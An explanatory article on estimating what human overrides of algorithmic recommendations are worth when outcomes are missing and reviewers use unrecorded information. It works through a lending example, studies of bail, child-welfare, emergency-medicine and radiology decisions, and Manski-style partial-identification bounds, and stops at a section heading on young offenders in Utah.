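# Bounding the value of human overrides when reviewers act on information missing from the decision log

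## What is an override worth, and why does the log not show it?

Banks, courts and hospitals often let an algorithm recommend a decision and leave a person to make it. For example, a loan officer decides whether to follow a credit model's recommendation to approve or refuse an application, and a judge decides whether to follow a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant or demand bail. People override these recommendations fairly often. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial of a pretrial risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the score's recommendation in 948 cases and went against it in 232 of them, about a quarter.

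An organisation wants to know whether overrides help before deciding whether to keep paying for review, narrow the reviewers' discretion or automate the decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, ask whether bail judges add valuable private information or bring back the biases and mistakes that motivated the algorithm.

The organisation's own records usually can't support a single figure for what overrides are worth, because they contain no outcome for a loan the bank never made and leave out some of what the reviewer knew when deciding. An analyst can still estimate a range of values, whose width depends on what the analyst is willing to assume.

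### One lender's decision log

An imaginary lender has 10,000 applications. For each one, an algorithm reads the recorded features, such as income and credit history, and recommends approving or refusing the loan. A loan officer, the reviewer, sees the recommendation and makes the final decision. A final decision that differs from the recommendation is an override, either to approve or to refuse. The lender's decision log holds the features of each case, the recommendation, the final decision and, if the lender granted the loan, whether the borrower repaid.

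The algorithm recommends approving 7,000 applications and refusing 3,000. Reviewers mostly go along with it.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommends approving (7,000) | 6,600, of which 1,320 fail (20%) | 400, outcomes never seen |
| Algorithm recommends refusing (3,000) | 600, of which 210 fail (35%) | 2,400, outcomes never seen |

Repayment data exist only for the 7,200 loans the lender made. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student consulting for a microlending company. Repayment data showed whether the model was right to reject applicants the loan officers had approved, but not whether it was right to approve applicants they had declined, because those applicants never received loans. The Dane County log has the same gap. The judge overrode the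 score 162 times to release defendants without cash bail, and researchers could see how those defendants behaved. The judge also overrode it 70 times to impose cash bail, and nobody can say how those defendants would have behaved without bail.

### Counting correct decisions

The worth of an override depends partly on things that did not happen. Statisticians handle these with potential outcomes: the outcome a case would have under each possible decision, whether or not anyone took that decision. Write D = 1 when the reviewer approves and D = 0 when the reviewer refuses. Write Y(1) for the result of approving, with Y(1) = 1 if the loan would fail and Y(1) = 0 if the borrower would repay. Every one of the 10,000 applications has a Y(1), including those the lender turned down. (Ben-Michael and colleagues code the lenient decision as 0, and so their Y(0) plays the same part.)

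A refused loan cannot default, so an analysis of lending needs only one potential outcome, whether the applicant would default if given the loan. Bail needs a second, because a defendant who has to post cash may pay, go free and still miss court. Ben-Michael and colleagues judge each decision only by what the defendant would do if released without cash bail, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

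A decision on a loan is correct if the reviewer approves an applicant who would repay or refuses one who would fail. Let R stand for the recommendation, coded in the same way as D. The value of overrides, V, is the result under the reviewers' final decisions minus the result had the lender followed every recommendation:

V = (number of cases where D is correct) − (number of cases where R is correct)

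Cases where D and R agree add the same amount to both terms, so they cancel. This removes the 6,600 loans that both favoured and the 2,400 applications that both turned down. The outcomes of those 2,400 are unknown, but we don't need them here. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) builds a method on this cancellation. One of its intended uses is the comparison at issue here, between people working with a model and the model alone.

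That leaves the 1,000 overrides. Reviewers approved 600 applicants against the recommendation, and they were right about the 390 who repaid and wrong about the 210 who did not. Compared with following the recommendations, these approvals produced 390 − 210 = 180 more correct decisions, a gain we can count directly from the log.

For the 400 overrides to refuse, let b be the number who would have failed. The reviewer was right about b of them and wrong about 400 − b, so the gain is b − (400 − b) = 2b − 400. Adding the two directions gives

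V = 180 + (2b − 400) = 2b − 220

Everything here except b comes from the log. Overrides do more good than harm if b is above 110, that is, if more than 27.5% of the people whom reviewers turned away against advice would have failed.

The arithmetic assumes what statisticians call consistency, which here means that an approved loan has the same outcome no matter who or what approved it. D'Amour adds that decisions on other cases must not affect that outcome either. A lender can violate the condition without noticing. If officers lower the credit limit or give advice when they approve a loan, an automated approval is a different product, and even the 6,600 agreed cases no longer cancel out.

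Counting correct decisions also treats the two possible errors as equally bad. One is a loan that fails; the other is a refusal to somebody who would have repaid. Equal weights are a choice, and no amount of repayment data can make it for the lender. The errors do not even fall on the same people: as D’Amour points out, a bad loan hits the lender's bottom line, while a mistaken refusal most directly hurts the applicant. Ben-Michael and colleagues fix the loss from one error at 1 and let the other vary. Doing the same here, with a loss of 1 for a bad loan and w for a mistaken refusal, gives

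V = (390w − 210) + (b − w(400 − b)) = (1 + w)b − 10w − 210

At w = 1, this is 2b − 220, as before. At w = ½, the overrides to approve are worth −15, compared with +180 under equal weights, even though the repayments are the same.

Reviewers in the example approve 7,200 applications where the algorithm recommends 7,000, so V mixes their skill at telling good risks from bad with their taste for lending. Angelova and colleagues isolate skill by comparing each judge's misconduct rate among released defendants with the rate the algorithm would produce if it released the same share of people. A judge who departs from the algorithm only because they prefer more releases then scores zero. V instead measures what would change if the lender switched overrides off and kept the algorithm's present cut-off.

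V also does not measure whether seeing a recommendation improves a reviewer's judgement. Measuring that requires comparing reviewers who see the algorithm's advice with reviewers who do not. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a trial which randomly withholds the advice identifies this difference exactly, but gives only bounds on comparisons with the algorithm acting alone.

### Why b is missing

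Better record-keeping would not have supplied b, because the outcomes in the data depend on the choices people made. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this situation. For example, a court learns whether a defendant comes back only if the judge let the defendant go.

The log records Y = Y(1) when D = 1 and no outcome when D = 0. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, write the observed outcome as the decision multiplied by the potential outcome, a common convention that puts a 0 against every refused case. An analyst who forgot this convention would read the lender's 2,800 refusals as 2,800 repaid loans. The paper also points out that in consumer credit, a default can appear in the data only if the bank approved the loan and the applicant then accepted the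 terms.

Many decisions do not have this problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a 2025 survey, retells a parable about a person deciding whether to take an umbrella. The umbrella does not affect the rain, so a record of past weather is enough to score any rule for carrying one, including rules nobody ever followed. Lending is different because a record of past loans is not enough to score every lending rule.

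Medical researchers studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did, and called it verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. If doctors select only certain patients for the reference test that establishes whether they are ill, a study of those patients can give a wrong estimate of how accurate a diagnosis is for everyone else.

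### The estimate that borrows from look-alikes

The usual remedy is to borrow the missing outcomes from similar cases. For each application that a reviewer refused against advice, the analyst finds approved applications with the same recorded features, X, and uses their failure rate. This works if, for every set of features x,

P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 0, X = x) = P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 1, X = x)

In words, refused and approved cases that look alike on record would have failed equally often. To estimate how often the refused cases would have failed, the analyst also needs approved cases with the same recorded features. The propensity, P(D = 1 | X = x), is the probability of approval for cases with features x, and it must be above zero wherever there are refusals. It averages about 94% among the 7,000 applications recommended for approval, so the lender has plenty of approved cases to compare with the refused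 ones.

Suppose the matches fail at 20%, like approved loans in general. Then b = 80, the overrides to refuse gain 160 − 400 = −240, and V = −60. On this estimate the reviewers cost the lender 60 correct decisions. (The sign depends on the weights as well. With w = 2, a mistaken refusal counting double, the same b gives V = +10.)

The method was almost certain to rate overrides to refuse poorly. If the cases matched to a refused case fail at rate r, the estimated gain from refusing it is r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1, which is negative whenever r is below one half. With equal weights, an algorithm that predicts well from the recorded features recommends approval only where r is below one half. The method therefore assigns a negative value to every refusal that overrides such an algorithm, regardless of who made it or why.

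This method credits reviewers for a refusal only if they read the recorded features better than the algorithm does. They can sometimes do so, since many pretrial algorithms are deliberately simple, including the one Angelova and colleagues study, as they note. But people usually hope that a human reviewer will use information the algorithm never saw, and the method assigns no value to that information by construction.

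### Facts that the log lacks

Suppose a loan officer phones an applicant's employer and hears that the firm is about to close, but the log has no field for the call. The officer has unrecorded information, which is a fact the reviewer knew when deciding that is absent from the log. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, include such information in their model of a manager who hires with an algorithm's help. The recommendation is a function of the recorded features, R = f(X), while the manager's decision responds to both R and private information U, which the algorithm never observes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the possibility of unrecorded information as compounding the problem of selective labels, because the decision that determines which outcomes appear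 may depend on facts missing from the data.

In a numerical example of the phone calls, 500 of the 7,000 applicants whom the algorithm would approve have a hidden warning of this sort, spread evenly across the recorded features. If approved, 52% of them would fail, compared with 19% of the other 6,500. Reviewers refuse 300 of the 500 and 100 of the rest. The approved group then contains 200 applicants with the warning, of whom 104 fail, and 6,400 without it, of whom 1,216 fail. That makes 1,320 failures in 6,600 loans, the same 20% as before.

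However, 156 + 19 = 175 of the 400 refused would have failed, so b = 175 and V = +130. The log is unchanged, so an analyst who matches on recorded features still gets −60.

This is unobserved confounding, the bias that arises when an unrecorded fact affects both the decision and the outcome. Both effects are necessary. Suppose officers are short-tempered on Friday afternoons and refuse more people then, but Friday's applicants repay at the same rate as other applicants. The 400 would still fail at 20%, so b = 80 would be correct. Angelova and colleagues give the result of a local football match as an example of such an extraneous influence on judges. The matched estimate rightly counts overrides made on that basis as bad decisions.

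The borrowed failure rate is also right when the missing information affects defaults but not decisions. For example, some applicants have an illness that will stop them working, but no officer finds out or picks up any sign of it. The illness causes defaults, but it doesn't bias the borrowed rate because it is equally common among approved and refused applicants with the same features.

When both links are present, the direction of the error depends on how well reviewers use what they know. When a reviewer refuses for a good hidden reason, b is larger than the matches suggest and the estimate understates the value of the overrides, so the estimate is least credible where review works best. Good screening also lowers the failure rate that the analyst uses as a benchmark. In the phone-call example, the 7,000 applicants would have failed at a rate of 21.4% if the lender had approved them all,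 but the reviewers' refusals lowered the rate among approved loans to the 20% that the analyst uses.

The estimate errs in the opposite direction when reviewers misread their private information. Suppose officers distrust people who have just moved to town, which the log doesn't record, but these newcomers are actually safer borrowers. Suppose 900 of the 7,000 are newcomers, who would fail at 10%, and the other 6,100 would fail at 21%. If officers refuse 300 newcomers and 100 others, the approved loans again show 1,320 failures in 6,600. But b is now only 30 + 21 = 51 and V is −118, so the estimate of −60 overstates the value of the overrides. This lender's log would be identical to that of the lender with the phone calls, so telling the two apart requires other evidence about what reviewers know and how they use it.

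Angelova and colleagues give the error a general form. An analyst who judges the algorithm by the outcomes of released defendants alone picks up a selection-bias term: the failure rate among everyone the algorithm would approve, minus the rate among those of them whom the reviewers did approve. For the lender this is

(1,320 + b)/7,000 − 1,320/6,600 = (b − 80)/7,000

The error in the default rate is zero only when b = 80, meaning that the reviewers' decisions are uncorrelated with the outcome among those 7,000 cases. With the phone calls, the error is 95/7,000, or less than 1.4 percentage points, which a credit department might well ignore. But the same error changes V, the number of correct decisions gained, by 190, more than three times the estimate itself, because all 95 uncounted failures are among the 400 overrides to refuse and each one changes V by two.

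## Do reviewers use facts that the log lacks, and do those facts help?

The two lenders' logs were identical, but overrides helped the lender whose officers phoned employers and hurt the one whose officers distrusted newcomers. To tell such lenders apart, an analyst has to separate three claims that people often confuse, each stronger than the last. The first is that reviewers decide differently in cases with identical records, which can happen simply because they are in a bad mood on Fridays. The second is that they decide differently because of facts missing from the record. The third is that those facts predict the outcome. An override based on such facts can be worthwhile only if the third claim is true. Even then, a fact that predicts repayment, such as a recent move to town, leads to worse decisions if officers draw the opposite conclusion from it.

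In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write a judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε), where X is the record, U is the judge's unrecorded information and ε is noise, such as the effect of fatigue. Both U and ε lead judges to treat identical records differently, so the amount of variation doesn't show how useful it is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi classify expressions of remorse as U and a defendant's demeanour as ε, though the two are hard to tell apart in a courtroom. Remorse belongs under U only if remorseful defendants behave better after release. They find limited evidence about when overrides improve decisions and when they worsen them.

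### Hotline workers and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study reviewers who knew more than the algorithm. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, computed from administrative data about the family. The fault replaced some of the model's inputs with zeros, so the displayed score was sometimes wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared calls that had looked the same on the workers' screens.

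Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. If they had followed the displayed score alone, the two rates would have matched. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and did so clearly only in the top band. The tool also marked some calls for mandatory investigation, which workers could skip only with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of these calls overall, and 57% of those that the tool had marked by mistake.

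The workers' extra information seems to have helped. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to offer the family services. Among investigated calls in the same score band, more than half of those with too low a score led to services, against 15% of the others. Nobody knows what investigations would have found for the calls that workers turned away, but the gap is hard to explain by selection alone. Multiplying the share of calls investigated by the share of those that led to services gives roughly 30% for all calls with too low a score and under 5% for the others. To close that gap, more than a third of the other calls that workers turned away would have had to warrant services, over twice the rate among those they chose to investigate.

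However, the facts missing from the score may still have been in the county's files. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers could still hear the call and see the correct family history in the data system. An analyst with the corrected inputs might have seen immediately that the cases differed. The episode is good evidence that people can catch a broken input, but weaker evidence that they know things no database contains. The offer of services is also another employee's judgement and only a rough proxy for whether a child was in danger.

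### Defendants' faces

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, found that judges respond to defendants' appearance, which court data usually omit. They trained a neural network on mug shots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict from the photograph alone whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial. In 9,604 cases not used for training, judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences was only 4.8 points. The researchers then altered images to raise or lower the prediction, and volunteers who compared them named two features, a well-groomed look and a heavy face. Judges released people with either feature more often.

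A judge might be right to look at faces if they reveal risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether they reveal enough to explain judges' decisions. Let m be the chance of jail that the network predicts from the photograph. The judges' jailing rate rises by 0.6103 for each unit of predicted rearrest risk and by 0.6963 for each unit of m. If judges used faces only as a guide to risk, one unit of m would have to correspond to 0.6963/0.6103 = 1.141 units of risk. Among released defendants, it corresponded to 0.6127 units. The face predicted rearrest, but only about half as strongly as the judges' behaviour would require.

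The missing outcomes could still rescue the judges, since nobody observes whether the 23.3% who went to jail would have been rearrested. Writing A for the unknown relationship among those defendants, the face is a good enough guide to risk overall if

0.767 × 0.6127 + 0.233 × A = 1.141

which gives A = 2.880, nearly five times the figure for released defendants. It would mean a difference of 59 percentage points in rearrest risk between the top and bottom quarters of m among the jailed. The difference between people arrested for felonies and for misdemeanours is 7.8 points. Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude, tentatively, that the judges' use of faces reflects error.

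That reading is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about how large A could be. It also assumes that judges would give risk they see in a face the same weight as risk they see in a criminal record. Rearrest also partly reflects whom the police choose to arrest. Proving an error requires a stricter test that allows for whatever else the judge may have known. These figures suggest that the face carries some information about risk but that judges rely on it too heavily. Reviewers probably differ in this respect, since Angelova and colleagues found that many bail judges, though not all, do worse than the algorithm when they override it.

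### A test that swaps decisions

Usually nobody can say which fact a reviewer relied on. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that does not require anyone to name it. The hypothesis under test is that the decision D and the outcome Y are independent among cases with the same recorded features:

Y ⫫ D | X

Suppose two emergency patients have identical records, and a physician admits one and sends the other home. One of them later bleeds badly. If the physician knew nothing useful beyond the record, the patient who bled is as likely to be the one at home as the one in hospital. If, across many such pairs, physicians usually admit the patient who later bleeds, they must be using information that the record lacks.

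The test runs as follows:

1. Pair up cases with identical or nearly identical records, and call the number of pairs L.
2. Count the wrong decisions in these pairs.
3. Toss a fair coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions and leave the records and outcomes alone. Count the wrong decisions again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, say 1,000. The share of swapped datasets with fewer errors than the real one, with ties settled at random, is in effect the p-value.

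When decisions and outcomes are yes-or-no, a swap changes the number of errors only if the two decisions differ and the two outcomes differ, so most pairs contribute nothing. Such a swap either adds one mistaken admission and one mistaken discharge or removes one of each. Unlike the sign of V, the result therefore does not depend on how anyone weighs the two kinds of error.

The test flags only decisions that fit the outcomes unusually well. If officers misread newcomers, their decisions would fit the outcomes unusually badly, so the test would miss them even though they depend on an unrecorded fact.

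### Bleeding patients in three hospitals

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score, uses nine characteristics such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor came back within 30 days.

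Physicians did not look impressive by this standard. They admitted 86% of patients and were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1, in line with clinical guidelines, would have been right 60% of the time. But the swap test gave a very different impression:

| Pairs | Pairs in which a swap changes the number of errors | Of these, physician admitted the right patient | p-value |
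|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | <0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | <0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | <0.001 |

Only the last row includes pairs whose records differ (265 of the 1,808). Of 1,000 pairs with identical records, only 44 were informative, and in 42 of those the physician had admitted the right patient.

The top row shows how easily a small sample can hide this. The physician was right in five of the six informative pairs. Coin tosses would get all six right 1 time in 64 and exactly five right 6 times in 64. Counting half of the ties at five gives 4/64, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold even though the physicians were the same.

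In simulations by Alur and colleagues, 1,200 cases gave an 80% chance of detecting a reviewer who was right in about 60% of pairs. With 200 cases, the reviewer had to be right in about 75% of pairs for the same chance of detection. Detection was easier in these simulations because every pair was informative, whereas fewer than one in twenty was in the hospital data. A lender with a few hundred overrides could therefore easily get a null result even if its officers know a great deal that the log lacks.

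Adding more pairs carries the opposite risk, because the extra pairs are less alike. If a physician admits the sicker-looking of two patients whose records differ, the record itself may explain the choice. The probability of a false alarm is at most

α + [1 − (1 − δ)^L] + 1/(K + 1)

where α is the chosen threshold, K is the number of swapped datasets and δ is the furthest that any pair departs from a fair coin toss. Identical records make δ zero. With 100 pairs, a δ of just 0.001 adds more than nine percentage points to the bound. In a simulation with 500 cases and a reviewer who had no private information, pairing every case produced a false alarm every time.

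It is less clear what the physicians knew. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and which the score ignores. A physician can ask about them, but they may also be in the patient's health record, so a better algorithm could perhaps use them too. Physicians may instead have used the exact blood pressure and test results, which the score groups into bands. When the researchers repeated the test with the exact values, no two patients matched perfectly, but among the 1,000 closest pairs, physicians were right in 36 of the 42 informative ones. The grouping therefore does not seem to explain much.

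### How much the extra information is worth

A small p-value means that reviewers know something useful, but they can still make worse decisions than the algorithm. Alur and colleagues built an artificial example in which an expert sees a fact hidden from the algorithm but combines it crudely with the other information. The expert's mean squared error was twice the algorithm's (2.67 against 1.33), yet the test detected the hidden fact in 94% of runs.

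*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on the same patients, tested whether the physicians' information could improve predictions. The researchers sorted patients into seven groups, chosen so that simple decision trees could barely separate high-risk from low-risk patients within a group. The physicians' decisions still distinguished between high-risk and low-risk patients within these groups. However, adding those decisions to the predictions for 724 held-out patients reduced the mean squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that was not statistically significant.

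This is partly because, within a group, knowing the decision D lowers the squared error in predicting Y by Cov(Y, D)²/Var(D), and squaring a small covariance makes it even smaller. Where physicians admit 86% of patients, Var(D) is about 0.12, so a covariance of 0.03 lowers the error by less than 0.01.

The information may be worth more if an organisation asks for it selectively. Alur and colleagues describe a rule that consults physicians in one of the seven groups and automates the other 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who came to harm and 53.6% of those who did not, while physicians admitted 77.0% of the patients who did not. Clinical guidelines recommend admitting at least 99% of patients who would come to harm, so the researchers caution against using the rule. It was also one of 2,187 candidates scored on the same 724 patients, so these results probably overstate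 its performance.

Chest X-ray readings show a similar pattern, but for a different reason. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung in 500 images. On average, neither side was clearly better. But all eight algorithms reported a collapse in the same 148 patients, and in that group the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of those without a collapse but missed between 7% and 27% of those with one. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they were interpreting the recorded image differently, not using unrecorded facts. The study used the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer, which may have favoured the human readers.

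*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) describes a measure from Guo and colleagues (2025) of how much an additional signal is expected to improve the best payoff a decision-maker can attain. The measure assumes that the decision-maker responds to the signal as well as possible. V includes only what reviewers actually do with their information, so it can be much lower, or negative.

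### Why the lender cannot run the test

The swap test requires an outcome for both cases in a pair. The hospital data nearly met this requirement because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment, and the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back. Alur and colleagues say this substantially reduces the selective labels problem.

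The researchers could not track patients who went to a hospital outside the system. Discharging a patient who recovered at home also counts as correct, even if a specialist would have treated the bleeding urgently had the patient stayed. Both gaps make physicians look better informed than they were, by an unknown amount. The test also assumes that the decision itself does not change the outcome, although hospital admission is meant to change it.

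For the imaginary lender, every informative pair is missing an outcome. A pair is informative only if the officer approved one applicant and refused the other, and the refused applicant's outcome is never observed. An analyst could substitute the failure rate of approved applicants with the same record, but that assumes that decisions and outcomes are independent among cases with the same record, which is the hypothesis under test.

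## What can be said with no assumption about the missing outcomes?

The lender doesn't know how many of the 400 applicants whom reviewers refused against advice would have failed. But b counts people in a group of 400, so it can't be lower than 0 or higher than 400. Putting those two values into V = 2b − 220 gives

−220 ≤ V ≤ +580

The economist Charles Manski set out this approach in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989). At the time, researchers with missing outcomes usually assumed that the missing cases resembled the observed ones, or built a detailed statistical model of why they were missing. Manski instead gave every missing outcome its lowest possible value, then its highest, and reported the range between the two results. Such ranges are called no-assumption bounds. They are a form of partial identification, in which an analyst who can't derive a single value derives the range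 consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, cites forerunners from as early as 1921 but dates systematic research to Manski's work.

### Filling in the worst and the best

Suppose Y(1) must lie between K₀ and K₁, and the log shows it only where D = 1. Its average over all cases is

E[Y(1)] = E[Y(1) | D = 1]·P(D = 1) + E[Y(1) | D = 0]·P(D = 0)

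The log supplies everything on the right except E[Y(1) | D = 0], the average among refused cases. That average lies between K₀ and K₁, so substituting each in turn gives the lower and upper bounds. When the outcome is yes or no, K₀ = 0 and K₁ = 1, and

P(Y(1) = 1, D = 1) ≤ P(Y(1) = 1) ≤ P(Y(1) = 1, D = 1) + P(D = 0)

Among the 7,000 applicants whom the algorithm would approve, the failure rate must lie between 1,320/7,000 (18.9%) and 1,720/7,000 (24.6%). The width of this range is the share of these applicants with no outcome.

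Manski illustrated the method with a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985. Six months later they could find only 64 of them, and 21 of those had a home. The share of all 106 men who had a home was therefore between 20%, if none of the 42 missing men had one, and 59%, if all of them did. This range is wide, but it holds regardless of why the 42 men could not be found.

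The lender's bounds are also sharp, meaning that no narrower range follows from the same data and assumptions. The log would be the same if b were any whole number from 0 to 400.

More data of the same kind would not narrow the interval in proportion to the number of applications, because a lender with ten times as many applications would also have ten times as many refusals with no outcome. Sampling error is a separate problem and much smaller here. If the lender treats its 600 overrides to approve as a sample from a longer run of such decisions, the measured gain of 180 has a margin of error of about 46 either way, while the missing outcomes can move V by up to 400 either way.

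The method needs a worst and a best possible value for the outcome. A lender that measures results in money can use the size of the loan as its maximum loss. A hospital's cost for one patient has no obvious ceiling, so the average cost has no upper bound. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, points out that an analyst can still bound a probability, such as the share of patients who would cost more than a given sum.

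### Agreements drop out

The interval for V would be much wider if the lender bounded the reviewers' and the algorithm's performance separately and then subtracted. The reviewers made 5,670 correct approvals, and between 0 and 2,800 of their refusals were correct, so their total number of correct decisions lies between 5,670 and 8,470. By the same reasoning, the algorithm's total lies between 5,490 and 8,290. V would then range from −2,620 (5,670 − 8,290) to +2,980 (8,470 − 5,490).

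This range is seven times too wide because its ends are impossible. Reaching −2,620 requires assuming that none of the 2,400 applicants whom both sides turned down would fail when the lender scores the reviewers, and that all of them would fail when it scores the algorithm. Guerdan and colleagues prove that taking the difference case by case, before computing the bounds, removes this spurious uncertainty, and they extend the result to other measures such as false positive rates. For a count of correct decisions, this narrows the range by twice the number of agreed refusals, here 4,800.

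With the agreed cases gone, let G be the measured gain from overrides to approve and n the number of overrides to refuse. With equal weights,

G − n ≤ V ≤ G + n

We can therefore tell the sign of V from the log whenever the absolute value of G is larger than n. We can't for this lender, because G is 180 and n is 400. Changing the weight w on mistaken refusals doesn't fix this, because the interval for V becomes −(210 + 10w) to 190 + 390w, which contains zero for every w.

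The log of a single branch of the same lender might show whether its overrides helped. Suppose the branch's officers made 100 overrides to approve loans, 20 of which failed, and only 30 overrides to refuse. Then G = 60, and the overrides gained between 30 and 90 correct decisions, with no assumption about the people the branch turned away. The same reasoning applies in court if the only question is how defendants would behave when released without cash bail. The Dane County log has 162 overrides to release and 70 to impose cash bail. It would show that the overrides helped if fewer than 46 of the 162 released defendants misbehaved, and that they did harm if more than 116 did.

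### When each action has its own outcome

So far, one fact about each applicant has determined whether approving or refusing was right. In medicine, each action often has its own outcome, and the doctor sees only one of them. If a patient recovers after surgery, for example, the doctor doesn't see whether the patient would have recovered on a drug. Every override, in either direction, is then missing the outcome of the action it replaced.

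Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, applied the method to comparisons of this kind. For overrides, let q be the share of cases in which the reviewer departed from the recommendation, and let ȳ be the average outcome observed in those cases, with higher values better. The average outcome had the reviewer followed the recommendation is unknown but lies between K₀ and K₁. The value of overrides per case, v, therefore satisfies

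q(ȳ − K₁) ≤ v ≤ q(ȳ − K₀)

The width of the interval is q(K₁ − K₀), the override rate times the range of the outcome. Because ȳ lies between K₀ and K₁, the interval always contains zero.

For example, suppose doctors override the algorithm for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 70 of the 100 recover. The overrides could have caused anything from 30 fewer recoveries, if all 100 patients would have recovered on the recommended treatment, to 70 more, if none would have. Even if all 100 had recovered, the range would be 0 to 100 additional recoveries, because all of them might also have recovered on the recommended treatment.

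Manski compared giving everyone a treatment with giving it to no one. One of each person's two outcomes is missing, so the interval has width K₁ − K₀. Without data, the effect could lie anywhere from −(K₁ − K₀) to K₁ − K₀, so the data halve the range but can't establish the effect's sign. The interval for overrides is narrower only because the effect is zero in agreed cases.

Each override with a missing outcome also widens the bounds by a different amount in the two settings. For a yes-or-no outcome, a medical override adds 1 to the width, since the doctor has seen how the chosen treatment turned out. An override to refuse a loan adds 2, because the same unknown fact makes the reviewer right and the algorithm wrong, or the reverse. The lender's total width is still smaller, because its other 600 overrides add nothing.

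Bail can fall in either setting, depending on which outcomes the analyst counts. If only behaviour on release without cash bail counts, the Dane County interval is 2 × 70/948, or 14.8 percentage points, wide. An analyst who also counts misconduct by defendants who post cash bail has to treat all 232 overrides as lacking a comparison, which widens the interval to 24.5 points and means it must include zero.

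### Assuming that refused applicants are riskier

The lower end of the lender's interval requires that none of the 400 refused applicants would have failed. A lender might reasonably object that its officers are not that bad at their jobs and that the people they refuse are, if anything, riskier than similar people they approve. In symbols,

P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 0, X = x) ≥ P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 1, X = x)

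This replaces the equality behind the matched estimate with an inequality. Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, call an assumption of this form monotone treatment selection, and note that their results, first published in 2000, also cover missing outcomes. Since matched approvals fail at 20%, b must be at least 80, and

−60 ≤ V ≤ +580

The matched estimate is now the lower bound. The lender is much closer to knowing whether overrides help, but still can't tell. Overrides to approve failed in 210 of 600 cases. If fewer than 180 had failed, the whole interval would have been above zero.

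The assumption doesn't limit how much riskier the refused applicants are, so it doesn't change the upper end. It also doesn't have to hold for every type of applicant, because V depends only on the total. For example, officers can misjudge self-employed applicants as long as they make up for it with other applicants.

It fails when reviewers misinterpret what they know. For the officers who distrusted newcomers, V was −118, well outside the interval, and nothing in the log would have revealed the problem. This kind of bias is a realistic worry, given the evidence that judges rely too heavily on defendants' faces.

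Noise in the officers' refusals is less damaging but leaves no margin of safety. If officers refused the 400 loans at random, each would have a 20% chance of failing, and b would average 80 with a standard deviation of 8. It would fall below 80 about half the time, and more often if officers were slightly biased toward refusing loans that would have been repaid. Some outcomes are also missing because applicants turned down the bank's terms. Rambachan and colleagues think researchers may find that choice hard to model. If the safest applicants leave for a better offer elsewhere, the people without a repayment record may be safer than those with one.

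Under the opposite assumption, that refused applicants are no riskier than similar approved ones, b is at most 80 and V lies between −220 and −60, so the overrides certainly did harm. The lender's conclusion therefore depends on whether it believes its officers' private information leads them to refuse riskier applicants or safer ones.

Manski and Pepper warn against confusing assumptions about who receives a treatment with assumptions about what it does. Monotone treatment response is an assumption about what a treatment does, for example that a drug never makes a patient worse. Every override to prescribe the drug would then be worth at least zero, and every override to withhold it at most zero, before counting costs and side effects. Combining assumptions can narrow an interval a great deal. In their earlier working paper, *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns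 to Schooling*, Manski and Pepper found that they could learn little about the value of schooling by assuming only that wages rise with test scores, but that adding monotone selection and monotone response gave fairly tight bounds.

### Young offenders in Utah

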